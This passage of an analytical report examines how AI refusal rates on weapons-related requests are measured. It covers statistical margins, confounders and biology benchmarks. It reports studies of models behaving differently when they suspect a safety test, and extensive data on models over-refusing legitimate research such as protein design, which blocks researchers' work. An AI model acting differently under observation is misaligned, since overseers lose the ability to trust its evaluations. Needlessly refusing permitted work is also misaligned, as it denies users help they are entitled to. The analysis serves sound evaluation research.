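| Child safety | 86% ± 4 | 89% ± 3 | −3 ± 5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 69% ± 9 | 61% ± 10 | +8 ± 13 |

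Neither difference is significant. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos 5 scored 54 percent plus or minus 14, 15 points below Opus 5, but the margin of that difference is about 17 points. By the standard formula, a margin of 9 points at 69 percent corresponds to only about 100 independent conversations. The same number of conversations would give a margin of 2.7 points at 98 percent, because the margin is widest when a model fails about half the time.

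The gaps between the API and claude.ai are easier to tell from chance. Opus 5's child safety rate was 86 percent on the API and 99 percent on claude.ai, a 13-point difference with a margin of about 4.5 points. Its suicide and self-harm rate was 69 percent on the API and 90 percent on claude.ai, a 21-point difference with a margin of about 13 points. The second result is less certain because the grouping of conversations could make its margin much wider.

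### Many conversations from the same user

Similar grouping occurs in records of real use, where one person can start many conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied requests for things a chatbot was unable to do, such as running code or opening a web page. In this study, a refusal is a chatbot's statement that it can't do the task, so the refusal rates don't measure safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

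The chatbot said it lacked the ability in 35.7 percent of 84 conversations where users asked it to run code, and in 25.3 percent of 221 where they expected it to read web pages. If the conversations were independent and the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. But the 221 conversations came from only 144 internet addresses, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a stand-in for users, and 26 of those addresses accounted for 47 percent of the conversations.

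If *ρ* were 0.5 for conversations from the same address, the 221 conversations would carry as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the p-value would rise from 7 percent to about 10 percent. This calculation ignores the smaller number of repeat users among those who asked the chatbot to run code. The gap already wasn't significant, but a correction this large could easily make a result just under the 5 percent threshold nonsignificant.

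### Comparing models on the same test cases

Two models are usually tested on the same cases, and a case that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each case, which cancels out the shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

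Suppose models A and B each go through the same 100 test cases once. Only the cases that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better. If A fails two cases and B fails the same two plus two more, the comparison rests on two cases. If the models were equally good, both of those cases would still go against the same model half the time. A significant result requires at least six differing cases, even if they all go against the same model, because six coin tosses all land the same way about 3 percent of the time.

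Pairing can reduce the number of conversations needed, though it can't make up for having so few failures. If B failed wherever A did and in a few other cases, about 385 test cases run once on both models would give 80 percent power, instead of 1,140. If the two models' failures were unrelated, pairing wouldn't reduce the number.

In a multi-turn test, the tester can't pair individual conversations exactly, because the simulated user responds to each model differently, but can still pair the results for each test case. Suppose all six failures came from one of the ten test cases, with A failing two of its ten runs and B failing four. The difference is 20 points in that case and zero in the other nine. The average difference is still 2 points, but its margin of error is about 4.5 points. A developer would learn more from reading those six conversations than from comparing the two rates.

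Miller recommends that developers publish paired differences with their margins. Without them, readers have to combine the margins of the separate rates, as in the comparison of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The resulting margin is too wide if the models tend to fail the same test cases, and too narrow if the printed margins ignore grouping and the reader wants to generalise to other scenarios. Readers who don't have the results for each test case can't tell which error is larger.

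### Comparing many models and risk areas

Each additional comparison adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If two equally good models are tested in ten risk areas, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Five models make ten pairs, which means 100 comparisons across ten areas, so about five would appear significant even if all the models were equally good. Exact methods produce fewer false alarms when failures are rare, but they also miss more real differences.

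Picking out the best score has a similar effect. If five models all had a true rate of 96 percent and each went through 100 independent conversations, the best and worst scores would differ by about 4.5 points on average. The Opus 5 card prints the best score in bold in many of its tables, and Anthropic notes beside several of those tables that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

A common correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten risk areas the threshold for each is 0.5 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, but detecting a gap between 98 and 96 percent then takes about 1,930 conversations per model in each area instead of 1,140.

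The correction may be too strict for a safety test, where missing a real decline in refusals of weapons requests could do more harm than investigating a false alarm. A developer could keep the 5 percent threshold and use it only to decide which areas to retest with new cases. If the models were equally good, the second test would show a significant difference in the same direction only about 2.5 percent of the time.

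## What can move the rate when the model's willingness has not changed?

A difference between two models can be far too large to be chance and still have nothing to do with weapons. In the single-turn test of harmful requests reported in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model had a harmless response rate of 96.34 percent (±0.16) on the API without a system prompt, compared with 97.46 percent (±0.13) for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap of 1.12 points is more than five times its margin of about 0.2.

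The test covers 16 policy areas, and Anthropic traces the gap mainly to two of them, illegal substances and disordered eating. In those areas, Opus 5 occasionally gave more operational detail than a harm-reduction answer needs, such as numeric targets for a particular user. If every area had the same number of prompts and these two accounted for the whole gap, the rate would have fallen by about nine points in each of them. A five-point fall in biological weapons alone would be more worrying, but it would lower the overall rate by only 0.3 points, and a small improvement elsewhere could hide it.

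Anthropic's automated audit, reported on the same card, suggests the opposite. One language model probes the tested model in about 3,200 sessions, and another scores its behaviour. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison, and Anthropic found no significant worsening on the separate measures for biological and chemical weapons.

Later models show the same mismatch between overall rates and weapons results. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model had a slightly lower single-turn harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances, but did better in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's multi-turn results as about level with Mythos 5's overall, despite a decline in biology.

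### Revised test sets

A tester who adds harder prompts will lower a model's rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a set contains 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and a model responds harmlessly to 99 percent of the easy prompts and 70 percent of the hard ones. Its overall rate is 96.1 percent. If the tester replaces 100 of the easy prompts with hard ones, the rate drops to 93.2 percent.

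Suppose a newer model scores 94 percent on the revised set. That is 0.8 points higher than the older model's score on the same set, but it looks like a decline next to the older model's published 96.1 percent.

The scores in Anthropic's February and July cards can't be compared directly, because the tests differed. The February card introduced new, higher-difficulty tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.18 percent on the harder single-turn test, which covered 14 policy areas. Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent in July, almost three points lower, but on different prompts covering 16 policy areas.

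When Anthropic retests an older model on a revised test set, the change in its score roughly measures the effect of the revision, but it also includes chance variation. For example, Claude Fable 5's child safety score on claude.ai rose two points between the July and September cards, which is less than the July score's 3-point margin of error.

### A different simulated user

In multi-turn tests, changing the model that plays the simulated user could also move the rate. That model changed from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the two in that role, so the size of the effect is unknown.

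Suppose the tested model gives dangerous help in 10 percent of conversations where the user keeps pressing after three refusals, and in 2 percent of the others. If one simulated user keeps pressing in a quarter of its conversations, the appropriate response rate is 96 percent. If another keeps pressing in three quarters, the rate is 92 percent. A safety-trained model playing the user might also soften the requests it is supposed to make, which would raise the rate.

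Anthropic's automated audit uses two investigator models, one of them a version of Opus 4.8 trained without safeguards, which makes its results less dependent on a single questioner. A multi-turn refusal test could likewise use two simulated users and report the results for each separately. If the tested models ranked in the same order with both users, the choice of user would be unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

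### System prompt and thinking mode

Adding the claude.ai system prompt can change a model's rate more than replacing the model does. These are the single-turn harmless response rates from the July card:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% |
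| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Opus 5 scored 2.2 points higher on claude.ai than on the API. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about half that much on the API, but by only 0.25 points on claude.ai. Sonnet 5 moved from second-last on the API to first on claude.ai. Opus 5 also declined more harmless prompts on claude.ai, though the rate was still low, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.09 percent on the API.

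As in the multi-turn tests, the thinking mode may account for part of Opus 5's gain on claude.ai. Thinking doesn't affect every model in the same way. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, run without additional safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 percent of the time with thinking on and 17.8 percent with it off. For Opus 5, the figures were 3.7 and 4.3 percent. A pooled rate for Opus 4.8 would depend heavily on the share of attempts run with thinking on. Prompt injection is a different problem from refusing weapons requests, so these figures can't be used to adjust the refusal rates.

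### Classifiers and unannounced changes

How a tester accesses a model determines which safety classifiers screen the requests. A provider can loosen or tighten these classifiers without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 had about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the removed blocks were on harmless requests.

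Suppose a classifier stops 200 of 1,000 biology requests and the model declines 5 percent of the rest. If both count as refusals, the refusal rate is 24 percent. If the classifier then stops 40 percent fewer requests, the rate falls to 16.4 percent, although the model still declines 5 percent of the requests that reach it.

When Fable 5.2's classifier blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead, so a block doesn't always end in a refusal. A tester who records only the text could attribute Opus 5's reply to Fable.

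Passing requests to a less capable model can make a safer system score worse. Anthropic ran about 1,000 audit sessions on Opus 5 with its classifiers switched on, and some of those classifiers passed requests to Opus 4.8. The combined system did slightly worse on several measures than Opus 5 alone because Opus 4.8 was more willing to cooperate. Anthropic still considers the combined system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable, so its help is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic says that at scores this low, measures such as help with chemical weapons mostly reflect willingness, not the severity of the help.

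Providers could also change a model, system prompt or classifier without announcing it, which would move the rate for what looks like the same product. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other causes, because the changes described so far all came with a new card or version number. Repeating the same prompts over time, as SecureBio does with BioTIER, can reveal that a system has changed but not which part of it.

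### Multiple-choice questions

Developers often measure dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but models respond to them differently than to open-ended questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model received every question twice, once with four possible answers and once without them. About a fifth of the questions had to be reworded to make sense without the answers.

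On the open questions, Llama 3.1 8B refused in about 10 percent of replies and Qwen3 8B in about 1 percent. When given answers to choose from, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open attempts. They also picked the correct answer about as often on questions they had refused as on questions they had always answered. This suggests that these models did not usually refuse open questions because they didn't know the answer.

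The instruction to reply with a single letter caused most of the change. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding that instruction cut the probability of a reply starting like a refusal from about 50 to 5 percent. Describing the question as multiple choice had much less effect. The choice of a letter formed quickly in the model's middle layers, before the slower build-up that normally leads to a refusal. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the components that most strongly supported the letter, signs of refusal partly returned in Llama, but not in Qwen.

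A model told to reply only with a letter has no room to decline politely or give a safe partial answer, which makes the result less surprising. The study also measured refusal differently in the two formats. It searched open replies for stock refusal phrases and counted any multiple-choice reply other than a letter as a refusal. Both models are small and seldom refused the open questions, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in leading commercial systems.

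A multiple-choice score can't stand in for a refusal rate. A model that answers 80 percent of such questions correctly has the knowledge, but it might decline most of them in an ordinary chat. If it also refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, users won't necessarily get correct help 4 percent of the time, because the test questions differ from the requests and the two figures may come from different models. Anthropic ran its automated tests of basic chemical and biological weapons knowledge on a version of Opus 5 without safety training, but measured refusal rates on the finished model. To connect knowledge with refusal, a tester would have to put the same open-ended questions to the same model and grade each reply for both correctness and refusal.

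### Do models refuse more when they suspect a test?

Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes detected that it was in a simulation. Such detection distorts a refusal rate only if it changes how often a model refuses.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) took 55 harmful requests from a test set on national security and public safety and gave each one 500 times to the open-weight model Qwen3 32B. They then sorted the replies by what the model had written about being tested.

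| Suspicion in the model's reasoning | Replies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model refused more than twice as often when it voiced suspicion of a safety test as when it did not. Part of that difference comes from the requests, since a blatantly harmful one may prompt both suspicion and refusal. Weighting each request equally shrinks the gap from 45 to 35 points. The refusal rate across all replies was 44.7 percent, and even if suspicion caused the entire difference, it would have raised that rate by only ten points. Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 requests that aroused the most suspicion, so the effect on an ordinary test set would probably be smaller.

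The paper tried to establish the cause by inserting a sentence about being tested into the model's reasoning. In the main comparison, compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about the model's abilities and one about its safety. However, the paper contradicts itself about which sentence led to more compliance, so this experiment can't establish the cause.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may accompany refusal more than cause it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suppressed internal signals linked to suspicion in open-weight models. One model, QwQ-32B, then refused less often, even in replies where it hadn't mentioned a test. Written suspicion explained only 4 to 10 percent of the decrease. About half came from components inside the model that contributed to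 both suspicion and refusal.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also concludes that recognising a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly linked, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. Recognising a test could even increase compliance. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request that seems to have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on behaviour mixed and describes a study in which models trained on documents about test design scored as safer without mentioning a test. Counting how often models write that they suspect a test would miss this kind of influence.

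The available figures for leading commercial models mostly concern how often they suspect a test, not whether suspicion changes their refusals. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Opus 4.8, for reasons Anthropic couldn't identify. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 5 mentioned possible testing in 9.8 percent of runs in one experiment, but told test material apart from records of real use 95 percent of the time when asked to compare them. That experiment was about sabotaging safety research, so it provides no estimate for biology or chemistry requests.

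If suspicion makes Claude models refuse more, Opus 5 could have scored below Opus 4.8 partly because it was less suspicious. No published figure tests this, whereas the transcripts directly support Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 gave overly detailed answers about drugs and eating disorders.

### When two published rates can be compared

Besides the shared test cases, grading and safeguards that any fair comparison needs, two rates must have the same measure, system prompt and thinking mode. To support a conclusion about weapons, they must also come from weapons requests. The July comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 meets most of these conditions:

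| What should match | Single-turn rates of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Measure | Same: share of prompts where the reply did not facilitate harm |
| Test set | Same: both scores belong to the July edition |
| Simulated user | Not relevant, because each prompt is a single message |
| System prompt and thinking mode | Same: no system prompt, with results pooled where a model offers both modes |
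| Safety classifiers | Same: Anthropic left out its production safeguards |
| Suspicion of being tested | Possibly different: Opus 5 voiced less of it in the audit |
| Subject | Too broad: 16 policy areas combined |

The comparison is good evidence that Opus 5 gave somewhat more harmful replies across the whole prompt set, but it is poor evidence about weapons. To compare the models on weapons, a reader would need both models' rates on biology or chemistry alone, with margins of error.

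Different developers usually measure rates under test conditions that differ in several of these ways, and no correction can make those rates comparable. When only one condition has changed, such as the simulated user, the tester can test an older model under both the old and new conditions. If its rate stays about the same, the change probably matters little for that model, though it could still affect a newer model differently.

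## Does a higher refusal rate mean better judgement of danger?

A model that refuses every request refuses all the dangerous ones, but it is useless. To find out whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, a tester has to measure its refusal rate on both.

Youden's J, a measure that medical researchers also use for diagnostic tests, combines the two rates:

*J* = refusal rate on dangerous requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

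Suppose a strict model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and 40 percent of harmless ones, while a relaxed model refuses 85 percent and 5 percent. The strict model has a J of 0.55 and the relaxed one 0.80, so the model that refuses less is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A model that separates them perfectly scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. A negative J means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

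J doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model that refuses every dangerous request and half of the harmless ones has a J of 0.5, and so does one that refuses 52 percent of dangerous requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. The first model obstructs many legitimate users, and the second helps with almost half of the dangerous requests. A tester who publishes J should also publish both refusal rates.

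Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench and SecureBio's BioTIER allow this comparison for biology. So does the benchmark in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark is designed for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps.

| Benchmark | Risky requests | Harmless or routine requests | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
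| RefusalBench | 47 prompts in the riskiest tier | 47 prompts | 19 models |
| BioTIER | 398 prompts | 144 prompts | 52 models |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 46 tasks with a concealed hazard | 61 tasks | 16 pairings of model and agent software |

### The same task with a more dangerous protein

Weidener and colleagues wrote their prompts in sets of three, each set requesting help with the same kind of protein design task for different proteins. The benign tier uses a human protein with no safety flag. The borderline tier uses a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use tier uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is under special US controls or requires the highest level of containment. A model that responds to biological risk should refuse more often at each higher-risk tier.

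On average, the models refused more often in the higher-risk tiers. Their strict refusal rate was 20.0 percent in the benign tier, 33.6 percent in the borderline tier and 41.8 percent in the dual-use tier. But individual models' rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across all prompts, and the models that refused most were often poor at telling the tiers apart.

| Model | Refusal rate, all prompts | Rank | Dual-use tier | Benign tier | J |
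|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 94.6% | 1 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 2 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 5 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 6 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 46.3% | 7 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 10 | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused questions about human proteins almost as often as questions about toxins. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

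Grok's lead of 0.11 in J over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is uncertain. Each rate for a single tier comes from 47 prompts, each sent five times. If all the replies were independent, the margin of error on this gap would be about 0.08. If replies to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.14, and the gap could be due to chance. The gap between Grok and Kimi is far too large to be due to chance.

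Newer versions of a model can also refuse more without getting better at telling dangerous requests from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 percent of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent, while both refused every prompt in the dual-use tier, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, since legitimate users lost access and the model refused no additional dual-use prompts. However, the test couldn't have shown an improvement on dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them. Opus 4.7 might still have been better at refusing more difficult or better disguised requests.

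The dual-use prompts all describe legitimate research, so it is also debatable whether a model should refuse them at all. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated J a second way, replacing the dual-use tier with their 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent of those, so its J rose from 0.13 to 0.92. GPT-5.4 Mini's J fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Gemini seems to recognise openly dangerous requests and answer most research questions about dangerous proteins, which may be what its developer intended. A low J can therefore result from either poor judgement or a different policy.

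### The developer's share in the result

A model's provider mattered far more for refusal than its country of origin. Weidener and colleagues found that, after adjusting for tier and task type, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Odds are refusals divided by non-refusals, so this doesn't mean 21 times as many refusals. If another company's model refused 20 percent of a set of prompts, 21 times those odds would correspond to a refusal rate of 84 percent.

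Grouping the replies by prompt gives a 95 percent interval for this figure of 14.6 to 30.3. Grouping them by model gives 5.7 to 77.6, which is more realistic because the comparison involves only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, no matter how many replies there are from each. Even the low end of 5.7 is a large effect.

Anthropic's refusal rate is an effect of its whole service, and not necessarily of its models' judgement. The graders assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that the refusals come from a few standard texts rather than from reasoning about each case.

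Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, reused the same 47 sets of prompts to find which part of the system distinguished dual-use requests from benign ones. With a Claude Opus model, the provider's own refusals were 55.3 percentage points more common in the dual-use tier than in the benign tier. Mahato then added two separate controllers, which could warn, edit or refuse after the provider had let a request through. One reduced the difference by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. A tester who looked only at the final result could have credited these controllers with a distinction that the provider had made.

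Mahato repeated the test on 104 new pairs of harmless and harmful questions. Both systems still intervened more often on the harmful ones. However, the results were compatible with intervention rates on harmless questions as high as 52 percent for one system and 41 percent for the other, well above the 20 percent limit Mahato had set in advance.

### Where over-refusal falls

BioTIER's results are more favourable to the same Claude models. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models and counted the top and middle tiers as prompts that a model should refuse to an anonymous user. Refusal rates on those prompts ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, so over-refusal was rare.

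The exceptions were mainly the models that refused dangerous prompts most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on dangerous prompts, 96.4 percent, but it also refused 23.7 percent of harmless ones, so its J was 0.73. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9 percent of dangerous prompts and only 11 to 14 percent of harmless ones, so its J was above 0.8.

J also depends heavily on which harmless prompts a tester chooses. Opus 4.7 refused 21.3 percent of them in BioTIER, where its J was 0.74, and 76.6 percent in RefusalBench, where its J was 0.23. RefusalBench's harmless prompts probably drew more refusals because they ask for working protein design methods, whereas many of BioTIER's ask for general explanations. BioTIER's harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and less practical than its dangerous ones, so a model could score fairly well just by refusing long, practical requests. Weidener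 and colleagues avoided this by keeping the task and prompt length similar across tiers.

A high overall refusal rate can also hide a weakness on a particular topic. The four models that refused most in BioTIER all did badly on the same narrow topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons. Opus 4.8 did not refuse consistently on 83 percent of the prompts about that topic, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. If many developers' models share a weakness, comparing their overall refusal rates won't reveal it.

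The rates can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, five to seven weeks later, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refusal rate on dangerous prompts, May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from last of the four models to second. The refusal rate on harmless prompts changed by at most about two points for any model, so nearly all of the change in refusals of dangerous prompts showed up in J. Gemini became better at separating dangerous from harmless prompts, and GPT-5.5 and Grok became worse. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July were blocks at the API, compared with none in May. Its improvement therefore seems to come from a new filter around the model, which can change the refusal rate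 without changing the model's own willingness to answer.

### Alarming words or real hazards?

In BioSecBench-Refusal, 14 specialists wrote tasks whose wording is misleading about how dangerous they are. The routine tasks come from published research, and many contain words such as "pathogen" or "toxin"; one resembles work on antivenoms. The other tasks read like ordinary laboratory work but involve a hazard that an agent can find only by analysing the attached data. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times on each of the 16 pairings.

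Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so its J was below zero. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which blocked the task before the agent began to reason. For example, the filter blocked 40 percent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 percent.

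Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a request's surface wording rather than its underlying biology. One of their arguments is that pairings that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence, because differences in general strictness would produce the same correlation. Suppose three models refuse 10, 20 and 40 percent of harmless tasks and 30, 50 and 90 percent of dangerous ones. The correlation is perfect, yet every model refuses dangerous tasks more than twice as often as harmless ones.

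The negative J is better evidence that wording matters, but the study's design made a negative value likely. The specialists removed obvious warning signs from the dangerous tasks and left them in many of the routine ones. Real dangerous requests may not be so well disguised, and the study doesn't measure how often wording and hazard conflict in practice. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task, and they present the refusal rate on these tasks as a measure of strictness.

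Refusals of BioTIER's harmless prompts are a partial check on whether a higher refusal rate means better judgement of danger. Of these 144 prompts, 60 are deliberately close to the boundary of risk, such as general questions about biosafety rules or how viruses evolve. The other 84 cover ordinary biology.

| Model | Harmless prompts near the boundary, usually refused | Other harmless prompts, usually refused |
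|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Marshall and colleagues interpret this as a refusal threshold that is too strict for borderline questions, not as a general aversion to biology. However, a filter that reacted to alarming words could produce the same pattern, because borderline questions also tend to mention pathogens and weapons. Such a filter would have more trouble catching BioTIER's dangerous prompts, some of which name no pathogen. Marshall and colleagues varied the tone, length and directness of these prompts so that models couldn't rely on obvious cues, and the strictest models still refused about 95 percent of them.

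RefusalBench provides further evidence that wording doesn't fully explain refusals. Among the benign prompts, all about human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1 percent of those about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6 percent of those about designing enzymes. The prompts name no dangerous organisms, so such names can't explain the difference. The models or their filters may be responding to how directly someone could apply the answer. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a reaction to other words, since they didn't test reworded versions of the same request.

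*ABC-Bench* (2026), another set of biology tasks for agents, includes one whose harmful purpose the writers concealed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, so these models can evidently refuse a task without an openly stated bad intention. But the task has no harmless version for comparison, so they might have refused any task on that subject.

The three biology benchmarks and ABC-Bench suggest that refusals depend on wording, subject and type of task, and less reliably on hazards that only analysis can uncover. More reasoning might help, but the evidence is weak. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the concealed hazards, compared with 13 percent when agents were asked to do the tasks. In one pairing, however, GPT-5.5 itself, rather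 than a filter, refused 20 percent of routine tasks under these instructions, compared with the 4 percent reported for ordinary requests. The instruction to look for danger may have made it more likely to refuse any task, hazardous or not. Filters also blocked so many tasks that few of the agents' own judgements remained to compare.

### What this says about conversations

RefusalBench and BioTIER use single prompts. BioSecBench-Refusal involves many steps, but the agent takes them while working on one request, without a user reacting to its replies. All three can show which subjects make a system refuse an opening request, but not whether it will still refuse after ten turns of persuasion. Marshall and colleagues warn that a model with a high BioTIER score could still comply when requests escalate gradually.

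A single-prompt test may also misjudge how much over-refusal inconveniences users in a conversation. If a model refuses a researcher's harmless question, the researcher can explain the purpose and may get an answer on the next turn, so the test may overstate the inconvenience. In other cases the test understates it, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to refuse. If a model wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless messages, independently of one another, about 18 percent of harmless conversations with 20 user messages will contain at least one refusal.

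A model that refuses everything would pass a multi-turn test that includes only users with harmful aims, just as it would get a perfect refusal rate on dangerous prompts alone. To calculate J for conversations, a tester also needs matched harmless dialogues, in which a user with a legitimate aim asks about the same subject for as long and just as persistently. In the restaurant example, the guest who extracts the recipe in small pieces would be matched with a guest with allergies who asks just as many questions about the sauce. The tester would then subtract the share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary refusal from the share of harmful conversations in which the model withheld the dangerous information throughout.

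The same approach can extend to chemistry. Marshall and colleagues describe a benchmark, FORTRESS, that pairs adversarial prompts with benign ones on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, political violence and crime, and scores models on both risk and over-refusal. A single score across those subjects would be a poor measure of performance on chemistry, so readers would need the chemistry results separately. Marshall and colleagues plan to add multi-turn conversations to BioTIER and suggest that its tiers could also work for chemical risks.

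### What over-refusal costs, and when it may be worth it

Over-refusal can shut researchers out of a large part of their work. Mahato found that the provider refused 33.1 percent of a set of legitimate biology questions with Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with none for Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. A company that builds a product on one of these Claude models can't recover the lost answers, because its software never receives them.

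Refusals do more damage when an agent works through a long task, because one refusal can stop the whole task. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who describes his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration". Boyle helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, so he isn't neutral, but the refusal rates on routine tasks support his complaint. Refusals also hinder some defensive work, since people who develop vaccines and antivenoms have to ask about pathogens and toxins.

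The case for accepting more wrongful refusals is that they usually only waste a researcher's time, while a wrongful answer could, in the worst case, contribute to many deaths. J gives both errors the same weight and doesn't account for how rare dangerous requests are, so the model with the higher J isn't always the better choice.

Suppose ten in every million biology requests are dangerous. A relaxed model refuses 80 percent of dangerous requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, for a Youden's J (the first rate minus the second) of 0.77. A strict model refuses 99 percent and 30 percent, for a J of 0.69. For each million requests, the strict model prevents about two more dangerous answers and wrongly refuses about 270,000 more harmless requests. The strict model is the better choice only if one dangerous answer does more than about 140,000 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If 1,000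 in every million requests were dangerous, that ratio would fall to about 1,400.

An answer that made a pandemic much more likely would easily pass either threshold, while one that repeated a textbook would pass neither. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how common dangerous requests are and how much the answers would help, and none of these benchmarks measures either. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone refused by a strict model can turn to a more permissive one, which reduces the benefit of a single developer being strict. Wintermute and colleagues add that other barriers, such as laboratory oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon, don't depend on the model.

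A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in July than in May, with almost no change on the harmless ones. A developer can also reduce wrongful refusals by applying different rules to different users. For example, opening BioTIER's middle tier to verified researchers would remove many wrongful refusals without helping anonymous users. But researchers might share their credentials, and verifying their identity doesn't establish what they intend to do.

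## What could a misuser gain from the requests that still succeed?

Residual compliance of 2 percent doesn't mean a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone first has to want a weapon and ask a model for help. The reply then leads to harm only if no other safeguard stops it, the content is correct and useful, and the person can act on it.

### From a reply to a weapon

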